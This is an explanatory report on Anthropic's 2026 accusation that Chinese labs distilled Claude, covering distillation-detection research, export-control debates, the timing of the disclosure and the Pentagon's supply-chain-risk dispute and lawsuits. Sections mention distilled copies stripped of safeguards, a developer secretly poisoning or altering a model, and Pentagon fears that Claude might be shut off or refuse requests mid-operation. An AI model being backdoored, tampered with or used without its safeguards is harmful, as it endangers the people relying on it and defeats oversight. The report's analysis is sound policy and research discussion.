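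CNAS overlooks how unevenly the exchanges were divided. It argues that each company's share of the tokens would be "orders of magnitude" larger than the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. On Lambert's assumption, MiniMax's share would be 20 to 50 times that amount and Moonshot's 5 to 13 times, but DeepSeek's would be smaller than the R1 set.

Volume is only a rough guide to how much a lab benefits from distillation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guessed that distillation could cut the computing needed to reach a given level several times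 over. It doubted that this would make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. In 2025, Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, combined.

Several people who build models think the benefit of distillation is shrinking. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay on beren.io by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly a starting point. The developer writes that the big gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Another model's answers do not help much there, because they show steps the model being trained would not have taken. Lambert made the same argument in a later post, *How distillation is used today*. He added that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that his field has had trouble updating its training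 recipes to learn from the newest models. He still thought distillation very useful for getting a model started in a subject where it is weak.

CNAS answers that capable companies in a highly competitive market would not go to this trouble without some benefit. That is a fair inference, but it shows only that the copying is worth what it costs. The cost may be low, so a company might sensibly keep distilling for a modest gain. The Zyphra developer suspects that Chinese labs distil because it is vastly cheaper than paying people to write training examples. Interconnected, a newsletter, argues that independent Chinese labs distil because they are short of good data, while labs inside large technology groups can draw on their parent company's users.

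Anthropic makes a much larger claim. Its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, said in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a Freeman Spogli Institute podcast from the summer of 2026, that American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and would be about 18 months ahead without distillation. He did not explain how Anthropic calculated this. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities shows Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14, so an 18-month gap would be wider than any it has recorded. Chhabra's estimate could still be right, because Chinese companies may have been distilling for much of that time, but no public evidence supports it. Sasha Baker, his counterpart at OpenAI, said on the same podcast only that distillation gave Chinese developers "a leg up" and that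 they would have very capable models without it.

Most outside estimates fall between Lambert's and Chhabra's. Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. In December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) called distillation's influence "plausibly significant" in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, and listed it alongside smuggled chips, espionage and other American contributions to Chinese models.

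CNAS explains why outsiders cannot settle the matter. The direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, which would take the Chinese company's own data and hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, but their developers may have either copied those skills or put their limited resources into the skills that sell.

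### Looking for traces in the models

Researchers have made some progress in detecting whether a model learned from another model's answers, which is easier than measuring what it gained from them.

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) proposed two measures. One compares a model's answers with those of its suspected source, and the other looks for slips in which a model identifies itself as another model. Claude, Google's Gemini and Doubao, made by the Chinese company ByteDance, all showed low levels of distillation. Such measures are suggestive at best, because two models can resemble each other just from training on the AI-written text that now fills the public internet.

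Later methods use the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words, which tend to be higher for text it was trained on than for new text. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses this difference to test whether a model was trained on another model's output. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) addresses the narrower problem of identifying which questions a developer used for distillation. In one test its method scored 0.855, meaning that, given one question used in the distillation and one that was not, it would rank them correctly about 86 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and older methods did no better than that.

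The most direct attempt came in October 2026. In *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained two sets of comparison models, one on the teacher's written-out reasoning and the other only on reference answers. They then measured how well a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning and checked which set the suspect resembled. The test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, so it should wrongly flag an independent model about one time in fifty. But the teacher had only 7 billion parameters and the suspects 3 billion, and training comparison models the size of Moonshot's would cost far more.

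Unlike these researchers, Anthropic knows what answers Claude gave the suspect accounts. All three companies have released models whose weights anyone can download, so Anthropic could in principle test whether those models assign unusually high probability to Claude's saved answers, compared with similar answers that the accounts never received. A positive result would be much stronger evidence of training than traffic patterns are, but Anthropic did not report such a test in its disclosure.

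### Safeguards and military use

Anthropic used the disclosure to make three policy arguments, and its traffic data bears on them only indirectly. The first was that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems.

The claim is plausible. OpenAI made the same point in its memo, and Baker said on the podcast that Chinese models are highly permissive about tasks that American developers work hard to prevent, but neither the disclosure nor Baker gave test results for the three companies' models. A model that a Chinese company built entirely by itself would also lack Anthropic's safeguards. How much distillation worsens the problem depends on how much more capable it makes the model.

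The second argument was that foreign labs "can then feed" the copied capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. Anthropic was describing a possibility and gave no example. There is better evidence that the Chinese military uses Chinese models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The contracts show that a commercial lab's models can reach the military, but not that anything taken from Claude did.

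Reuters reviewed Chinese research documents, some compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. Its report, carried by MyJoyOnline, said researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army made wide use of distillation to build small, specialised systems that they could run locally. Jamestown found that distilled models were already in use, or proposed, for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. These findings make Anthropic's fear more credible, but they concern military researchers doing their own distillation, not DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax passing on Claude's abilities.

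### Do the findings support export controls?

The third argument was for export controls, which the administration was loosening at the time. Critics cite fast Chinese progress as proof that the controls do not work. Anthropic replied that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that extraction on such a scale requires advanced chips. Limits on chips would therefore restrict both ordinary training and distillation.

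Others have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts. TechRadar argued that distillation does not need the restricted chips, because someone else has already paid for the expensive part. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, treated distillation as a way around the chip controls.

Anthropic's claim that extraction requires advanced chips is the weakest step. Claude's answers came from chips in the data centres that serve Claude, not from the Chinese companies' own. Lambert saw this as one of the attractions, since a company that cannot buy enough chips can in effect rent them by the question. Fine-tuning on the answers is also cheap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. A model of R1's size uses 37 billion parameters at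 a time, and MiniMax's share comes to 325 billion tokens at the top of Lambert's range:

6 × 37 billion × 325 billion ≈ 7 × 10²² calculations

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so one pass through all of MiniMax's material would need less than 2 per cent of that.

The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, where a model must generate huge numbers of its own attempts on its developer's chips. Chhabra said on the podcast, "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen." Guyot (2026) took a similar view in November, writing in *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* that distillation lowers some costs without removing the limits imposed by scarce computing power. But this defence is in tension with Anthropic's other premise, that Claude's answers explain much of China's progress. The more of that progress comes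 from reinforcement learning, the more chips matter and the less Claude's answers explain, though both can matter to some degree.

A more modest version of the argument holds up. If Chinese companies got substantial help from American models, their progress is not clear evidence that the controls failed. Smuggling is another possible explanation for that progress. Just Security cites a senior American official's statement that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, which would be a failure of enforcement. Lambert's case for the controls does not depend on Anthropic's findings. He doubted that distillation was crucial and considered it almost impossible to prevent, and he thought restricting chip sales would do far more than trying to stop it.

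The modest version of the claim also has the least support for DeepSeek, the company that started the argument. Critics of the controls based their case largely on DeepSeek's R1, but DeepSeek accounts for about 1 per cent of the exchanges Anthropic counted. Anthropic gave no dates, so outsiders can't tell whether those exchanges came before or after R1.

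## Was the timing deliberate?

News of Hegseth's summons broke on Monday morning, and a few hours later Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude. Anthropic may have timed the accusation to strengthen its position with the Pentagon before Tuesday's meeting, or to influence the debate over chip exports to China, eleven days after OpenAI and Google had reported distillation of their own models. The two events may also have fallen on the same day by chance. Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly why it chose 23 February, so the case for each explanation is circumstantial.

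The explanations can also overlap. Anthropic could have written the accusation with chip exports in mind and then picked a day when it might also help in its dispute with the Pentagon.

### 36Kr's lobbying charge

The Chinese technology news outlet 36Kr called the disclosure a lobbying document that Anthropic had timed to coincide with the Pentagon negotiations, according to *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, ChinaTalk's survey of Chinese commentary. On this view, Anthropic was invoking the threat from China to win a contract dispute. ChinaTalk mentions no leaked message or inside source, so the charge is based on the date and on Anthropic's motive.

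Anthropic had an obvious motive for such timing. Before the meeting, a senior Pentagon official told Axios, "The problem with Dario is, with him, it's ideological." That suspicion gave Anthropic good reason to remind Washington that it was on America's side against China, as Amodei had done in October when he answered Sacks. The Pentagon was also looking for leverage. It had signed an agreement with xAI and was close to one with Google, and officials reportedly hoped these deals would put more pressure on Anthropic, according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic Alleges Massive AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms Amid Pentagon Tensions*, which cites The New York Times.

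Anthropic could also have timed the accusation deliberately, since it knew about the meeting before the public did. Fox News, which has a large Republican audience, got the accusation early, along with an interview with Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. But Republicans were also deciding which chips China could buy, so Fox was just as good a place to argue about exports.

The disclosure's content gives little support to the charge that the timing was deliberate. Anthropic did not mention the Pentagon or Claude's work on classified networks. It did warn that authoritarian governments could use copied capabilities for mass surveillance, which is close to one of the two exceptions, but it did not compare this with the uses it was refusing to allow the US military. The accusation also did not address the Pentagon's complaint that a supplier wanted a say in how the military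 used its product, so Hegseth could accept everything Anthropic said about DeepSeek and still insist on all lawful uses.

Three days later, Anthropic openly cited its record on China to defend itself against the Pentagon. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei said the company had given up revenue by cutting off Chinese firms, some of which the Department of War itself had designated as Chinese Military Companies. He also mentioned the state-sponsored cyberattacks that Anthropic had shut down and its support for chip controls. He did not mention the distillation campaigns. If Anthropic had published the accusation to help in this dispute, that statement would have been the obvious place to use it.

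The accusation may also have been omitted because it had become an embarrassment by Thursday. On the day it came out, readers commenting on Slashdot's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Companies of Siphoning Data From Claude* (2026) were already mocking Anthropic for complaining about theft when it had trained Claude on other people's work. Unlike Amodei's other examples, which showed Anthropic protecting American technology, the accusation revealed that 24,000 fraudulent accounts had got past the company's checks, at a time when officials were threatening to call it a supply chain risk. But Anthropic could have foreseen that the failure of its checks would look bad before it published the accusation, which is a reason to doubt that it ever saw the accusation as a bargaining tool.

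### The fight over chip exports

The export-control explanation matches Anthropic's disclosure, which presents distillation as a reason to keep export controls. Those controls were unsettled in February 2026.

In December, Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, made this policy on 13 January in a press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule covered the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. An exporter had to show that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips for American customers, that the Chinese buyer had procedures for screening its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product.

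The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, so officials no longer started from the assumption that they would refuse an application. This gave opponents of the sales a decision to argue over with each application.

They still had time to argue because, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Herald, disagreements over the conditions were holding up H200 shipments on 23 February. Trump had also changed his mind about chips before, which gave a precedent to anyone who wanted him to reverse himself on the H200. In August 2025 he suggested that Nvidia might sell China a scaled-down version of its more advanced Blackwell chip, but he later decided to keep the most advanced chips for American companies.

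In late January, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, wrote to the commerce secretary that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support with its R1 model. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that he cited Nvidia's own description of "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware". Two weeks later OpenAI sent its memo to the same committee. DeepSeek was therefore already the main example in the argument when Anthropic joined it. Anthropic's post featured DeepSeek prominently even though the lab accounted for so few exchanges, and Lambert, writing in Interconnects that day, took this as a sign that the post was "more about the big picture than the details".

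### The official's claim about DeepSeek

A third story about American AI and China came out that Monday. A senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used them. The official added that DeepSeek had probably relied on distilling American models, including models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

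The claim is hard to assess because the official was anonymous and would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment. The distillation allegation may not be independent evidence, since Reuters noted that it echoed earlier allegations by OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic told Fox News that it had already shared its findings with the government, so the official could have been repeating them.

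Even so, the claim shows what people in Washington were arguing about that day. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, agreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that selling advanced chips to China would make Chinese companies such as Huawei less eager to catch up. Opponents feared that the chips would end up with the Chinese military. The official's account helped the opponents because it suggested that a leading Chinese lab owed its next model to banned American chips and American models. During its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was making nearly the same argument as this official of the same administration. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic and the official coordinated.

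DeepSeek's plans suggest a more specific reason for the date. Reuters said its new model could appear as early as the following week. The Decoder linked the leaks and the distillation complaints to that release, and suggested DeepSeek might be about to make "another major splash". If American companies expected a repeat of the alarm over R1, they had reason to tell the public beforehand that Chinese models drew heavily on American ones. Anthropic warned in the disclosure that "the window to act is narrow", but did not say what would close it.

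Klein came closest to explaining why Anthropic had gone public. He told Fox News that naming the companies could lead to "thoughtful government action", or at least to contact with the companies. His policy comments focused on chips and on reinforcement learning, which he described as the part of the advantage that chip controls do not protect. He also said that Anthropic had no evidence of the Chinese government directly coordinating the campaigns, which the company might have been slower to concede if it mainly wanted to alarm the Pentagon.

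Anthropic kept pressing the issue of distillation after its relations with the Pentagon had collapsed. While it was suing the government, its co-founder Jack Clark privately briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee. The briefing focused on distillation and export controls rather than the lawsuit, according to a summary of Axios's report. In July, Sarah Heck, who had sat beside Amodei at the meeting with Hegseth, publicly thanked the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, for speaking out about distillation. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes her calling it "IP theft and industrial espionage". Anthropic had also cited distillation as a reason for cutting off Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, before the Pentagon asked for all lawful uses across the board.

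This long record is good evidence that Anthropic cared about distillation for its own sake, but weaker evidence about why it published on 23 February. No scheduled chip-policy event required that date, and an accusation on the 19th or the 26th would have served the purpose about as well.

### When did Anthropic choose the date?

The press coverage offers some clues, because it began before Anthropic announced the accusation on X. Bloomberg Law carried its first report at exactly 1:00 p.m. in Washington, which is 10:00 a.m. in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters. Anthropic posted on X at 1:15 p.m. Fox News claimed to have obtained the report first, while Roth (2026), in *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and other Chinese firms of using Claude*, credited The Wall Street Journal with an earlier story. The time of Anthropic's post comes from its identification number, which encodes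 when it was posted and appears in the link that ShiZhen AI provides in *Anthropic Accuses Chinese AI Labs of Large-Scale Distillation Attack*.

Several newsrooms had evidently seen the material before Anthropic announced it. The round hour suggests an embargo, in which reporters get a document early and agree not to publish before a set time. Fox had interviewed Klein and asked all three Chinese companies for comment, and other outlets needed time to write and edit their stories. Anthropic probably made these arrangements before Axios published its report on Monday morning. If so, the accusation was not a hurried response to that report.

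But the accusation could still have been connected to the meeting. Hegseth's invitation must have reached Anthropic before Axios wrote about it, perhaps by several days, and no public source gives the date. If Anthropic arranged an embargo on Friday, it could have done so before or after the invitation arrived. The embargo could also have lasted only a few hours, since a company with a finished post can brief reporters at ten and publish at one. Fox's article mentions the summons and credits Axios, so Fox was still working on it on Monday.

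An early decision to make the accusation would not clear Anthropic of the wider charge either. Its dispute with the Pentagon was already public, so Anthropic could have planned the accusation to improve its standing in that dispute before anyone had mentioned a meeting.

The accusation also depended on an investigation that took time. Klein said the campaigns had lasted from weeks to months. Anthropic wrote that it had followed MiniMax's process "from data generation through to model launch", which implies that MiniMax had released the model before Anthropic finished the post. The investigation therefore explains why the accusation did not come out much earlier, but Anthropic could have held the finished post for a few days or published it a few days sooner.

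### How surprising was the coincidence?

The coincidence is less surprising than it looks, because news from the Pentagon dispute was frequent. On at least seven of the 15 weekdays from 16 February to 6 March, there was a development that would have made the accusation look well timed: the Pentagon's confirmation that it was reviewing the relationship, the summons, the meeting, Amodei's refusal, the blacklisting, the formal letter and Amodei's apology. An accusation made on a random weekday in that period had nearly an even chance of falling on the same day as one of these developments.

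A sceptic can fairly reply that the accusation came the day before a decisive meeting, and that the chance of hitting that one weekday out of 15 is about 7 per cent. That is the relevant figure only if the other dates would not have raised suspicion. 36Kr's charge concerns the negotiations as a whole, so it could have been made about most of those dates.

Anthropic also did not control when Axios published its Pentagon story, which had defence officials among its sources. If those officials had kept quiet until Tuesday, the accusation would have come out on a day with no Pentagon news, though still on the eve of the meeting. The shared date is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions. It matters more whether Anthropic already knew about Tuesday's meeting when it chose Monday for the accusation.

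After the Axios story came out, Anthropic had about three hours to postpone its accusation but went ahead. It may have thought the accusation would help, or at least do no harm. It may also have been unwilling to ask several newsrooms to hold stories they had ready.

### The likeliest explanation

The evidence fairly strongly suggests that export controls were the main reason Anthropic published the accusation in February. That explanation fits the accusation's text, Klein's interview and the company's actions before and afterwards, and it does not require a hidden motive. Fudan University researchers critical of the American accusations also connect them with export controls, and expect further controls to target models and algorithms more directly.

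The evidence on the choice of day is much weaker. The timing is somewhat more likely to have been a coincidence than planned around Hegseth's meeting, mainly because the accusation was awkward to bring to the Pentagon and Amodei didn't use it on Thursday. But Anthropic's communications staff would have known about the dispute, and someone probably considered how the accusation would look beside it. 36Kr may be right that Anthropic welcomed the timing, but little evidence besides the dates supports its stronger claim that the Pentagon negotiations were the reason for the disclosure.

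The invitation from Hegseth's office and the message in which Anthropic offered reporters the story would settle most of this. If Anthropic fixed the publication time before it received the invitation, it cannot have chosen Monday because of Tuesday's meeting. If the invitation came first, the lobbying charge becomes considerably more plausible, though still unproven. Reporters at Bloomberg, Fox News and The Wall Street Journal presumably know when Anthropic contacted them, so one of them could provide that date. Testing the wider charge would require Anthropic's internal messages about the post, especially any in which its policy staff discussed how the accusation might help the company at the Pentagon.

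## How did the Pentagon connect Chinese copying with its own demands?

The clearest link between the two disputes is a short remark that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator with Anthropic, made on the technology podcast All-In. The hosts recorded the episode, *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), on the evening of 5 March, just as news broke that the Pentagon had formally notified Anthropic of the supply chain risk designation. They released it the next day.

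About 26 minutes in, one of the hosts, David Friedberg, asked whether the Pentagon debated the morality of letting a machine decide to kill. Michael said that such systems were nowhere near ready, so there was little to debate. He then recalled telling Anthropic, as he would tell any AI company, that "your models are getting stolen by the Chinese". He said the Chinese would remove the guardrails and use the models against the United States, yet "you want our models to be less capable against your models". The automatic transcript is garbled in places, so a word or two may be wrong, but the sense is clear.

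The hosts agreed and changed the subject. They were a friendly audience. Jason Calacanis had worked with Michael at Uber. David Sacks, a regular host who was away that day, was the White House adviser who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering.

Michael did not mention Anthropic's disclosure, then ten days old, or say when he had made the point to Anthropic. He may have made the point before the disclosure, because Anthropic had been warning about Chinese distillation since September 2025. The argument does not seem to have been central to his case. He gave Pirate Wires (2026) a long interview on the day of the recording, and the published account covers missiles, drone swarms and the Maduro raid but not Chinese copying.

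### Does the argument work?

Spelled out, Michael's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Chinese companies are copying American models, including Claude.
2. The copies will lack the guardrails of the originals.
3. China will use the copies against the United States.
4. Anthropic's conditions would leave the US military with a less capable Claude than the copies it faces.
5. Anthropic should therefore drop its conditions.

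There is good evidence of copying, but "stolen" overstates it, since the accusation concerns Claude's answers and not its weights. A model trained on another model's answers is usually weaker than the original, so if the Chinese copies were made this way, the US military would normally start with the better model.

Anthropic's disclosure had made plausible warnings about lost safeguards and military use, though no public evidence ties the Chinese military's models to Claude.

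Michael's argument fails when he turns from the copies to the Pentagon's own Claude. A copy loses model safeguards, but Anthropic was insisting on two usage restrictions, which don't change the software. Removing the safeguards from a Chinese copy therefore doesn't mean that a contract clause weakens the original.

Michael may have had model safeguards in mind on both sides. He did worry that Claude might refuse a request in the middle of an operation. If so, his remedy of a new contract would not have worked, because a model trained to refuse something would still refuse it. The government's lawyers later made a similar point, telling the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Judge Rita Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the blacklisting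 by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February.

### An opponent without limits

The argument is stronger if it is about what the military is allowed to do with Claude, regardless of Claude's capabilities. If China uses AI in weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, and the United States has promised a supplier not to, China might gain an advantage even with a worse model. Pei-Shiue Hsieh, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, has made a similar argument.

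Michael's examples on All-In show why autonomy could matter so much. A defender might have 90 seconds to pick out a hypersonic missile from its decoys, which is too little time for a person. In Ukraine, jamming cuts drones off from their operators, and both sides are starting to use AI so that a drone that has lost contact can search an area for its target by itself. A military that insists on human approval for every strike would lose the use of its drones whenever the enemy jammed them. Michael also said that China can force its drone makers to build drones that work in swarms.

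This version of the argument doesn't apply to one of the two exceptions, the ban on mass surveillance of Americans. That ban gives Chinese drones no advantage, and its purpose is to protect Americans from their own government, whatever China does.

The argument is stronger on autonomous weapons, but the two sides were closer than it implies. Michael himself said that Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for hypersonic missiles and for drone swarms attacking a base. He and Amodei also agreed that AI was not yet reliable enough for weapons that put civilians at real risk, and Michael said on the podcast, "We're not even close to there yet." Amodei had told Hegseth at their meeting on 24 February that Anthropic's red lines had never stopped the Pentagon from doing its work, and Michael gave no example of an operation they had prevented.

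Michael replied that he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years and did not want to go back to a supplier each time he thought of a new one. His objection is reasonable because armed forces plan and train years ahead, so a restriction could hold them back long before it blocked an actual operation. Even if Anthropic was right that its terms had not hindered the military so far, they might hinder it a lot later.

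But Chinese copying adds little to that objection, because Michael would have had the same reason to object if Chinese companies had built their models entirely on their own. The objection is also a reason to choose another supplier, and xAI had already accepted all lawful uses.

If an opponent without limits is a reason for the United States to drop Anthropic's limits, it is also a reason to drop legal limits and the Pentagon's internal rules. Michael did not want to drop those. He said that the department would follow its own policies, and that Congress could act if it wanted more. He disagreed with Anthropic over who should set the limits, and Chinese copying is not relevant to that question.

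### Dependence, shut-offs and tampering

Michael said on the podcast that autonomous weapons and surveillance "were not the real issues". He was more worried that Anthropic might tamper with the Pentagon's system or shut it off when it was needed.

These worries began with the Pentagon's dependence on Claude. Michael took over the department's AI work in August 2025 and read the contracts. He told Pirate Wires that he found 25 pages of restrictions, including a ban on planning strikes with missiles or bombs. Lin's account of the terms in force by January 2026 does not list such a ban, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks, so Michael may have been describing terms that were gone by the time of the ultimatum. Claude was also hard to replace because Anthropic had placed its own engineers with important military commands, including the one now fighting in Iran, to a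 greater extent than its rivals had.

Michael therefore asked Sam Altman to get OpenAI's models ready for classified work. According to Michael, Altman agreed but urged him not to call Anthropic a supply chain risk, saying it would be bad for the industry. Ma reports that Michael said he wanted all the companies on the same terms because he needed redundancy. Depending on one supplier is a good reason to find a second, but it does not explain why the Pentagon also had to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk.

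Michael justified the designation by citing the fear that Anthropic could shut Claude off or tamper with it. On the podcast, he said that Anthropic kept control of the system that runs Claude on Amazon's government cloud. When a host added that the company could therefore change the model's weights as it liked, Michael agreed. He told the court on 17 March that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

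The government did not maintain this claim and offered nothing to rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a model once it is installed. Michael's next declaration, a week later, dealt only with future updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and that the danger was a poisoned new version.

Michael had also raised that danger on the podcast, suggesting that a rogue developer might poison a model to make it give bad answers. This is harder to dismiss, because nobody can fully inspect what a large language model has learned. But the same is true of the models made by OpenAI, Google and xAI. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

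The risk of poisoning was also Michael's reason for extending the ban to contractors. He was happy for Boeing to use Claude to design commercial jets, but not fighters, and he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with it. This ban was much narrower than the one in Hegseth's post a week earlier, which as written would have stopped Boeing from using Claude to design commercial jets too.

### China in the Pentagon's official reasons

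Michael's argument about Chinese copying does not seem to have been part of the formal case against Anthropic. Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a memorandum of 2 March, which Lin quoted at length. He wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen in stages, as the company insisted on its terms, asked for a role in approving operations, became "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin's account of the memorandum includes nothing about distillation, China or foreign staff.

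On the podcast, Michael had described Anthropic as a victim of Chinese theft, but after the company sued, he presented Chinese spying as a possible risk within it. According to Shopifreaks' *Pentagon flags Anthropic's foreign workforce as a national security risk* (2026), he argued in a court declaration that Anthropic's foreign employees, some of them from China, made it more vulnerable to adversaries. He cited China's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese citizens and organisations to help the country's intelligence services.

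Michael acknowledged that other leading American AI companies also employ foreign staff, but said that their leaders' credibility and "consistently responsible and trustworthy behavior" made up for the risk. The Pentagon's objection therefore rested on its distrust of Anthropic's leaders, since foreign staff did not set the company apart. The Pentagon had also vetted the company for its Top Secret clearance. Lin did not mention foreign staff when she set out the government's reasons in August, which suggests that its lawyers had not relied much on the point.

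The Pentagon could have cited the fraudulent accounts in the disclosure as proof that Anthropic could not protect its own technology. Perhaps the department saw that this charge would not fit the law, which concerns threats to the government's systems. The copying took place on Anthropic's commercial service and did not affect the models the Pentagon was using.

The laws behind the designation are aimed at foreign enemies. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying the older of the two laws described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Calacanis said on the podcast that the label had been used against Russian and Chinese companies but never an American one. But the best-known bans on Russian and Chinese suppliers, those against Kaspersky and Huawei, rested on other legislation. Legal observers do agree that the label's use against Anthropic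 was new. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a diary of a July court hearing, Parloff (2026) called it "unprecedented".

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to bring challenges in two courts. The older law, Section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law, Trump's order and Hegseth's post before Lin in San Francisco. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA, defines risk more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under it.

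| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Lin | Blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the FASCSA designation |
| 27 August | Lin | Rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the FASCSA designation, 2–1 |

In her March injunction, Lin called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning it had punished Anthropic for speaking out. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

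Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit weighed the harms differently. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the court compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained vital AI during a war. The court did not yet rule on whether the designation was lawful, but it agreed to decide that question quickly.

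The judges heard arguments in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas worrying that the model was "still unpredictable", while Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They seemed to regard this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude. Amodei had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons.

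Lin's final ruling in August depended on the government's motive. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the blacklisting, and the government then had to show that it would have blacklisted the company without them. Lin found that only Anthropic had met its burden. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael, in his memorandum, had treated its dealings with the press as part of the risk. The government had no record of a supply chain concern from before the dispute became public, although the two exceptions had been in force for about two years.

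She also found serious faults in the procedure. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure was available, but he did not discuss any. The government also had not behaved as if it feared sabotage, since in April it began discussing how agencies could use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, for cybersecurity. Anthropic lost one significant claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

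The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the majority's reasoning. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so it can apply even if Anthropic's intentions are noble.

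The majority also answered Anthropic's evidence that it could not reach installed models. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions "trapped in amber". This is the strongest version of Michael's fear of a shut-off, because a military that depends on a supplier's next model is exposed to that supplier's choices even without a hidden switch. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and can test it first. But if the Pentagon rejected a bad update after testing, it would still need a good one from somewhere.

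Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" appears in the law beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that the word covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

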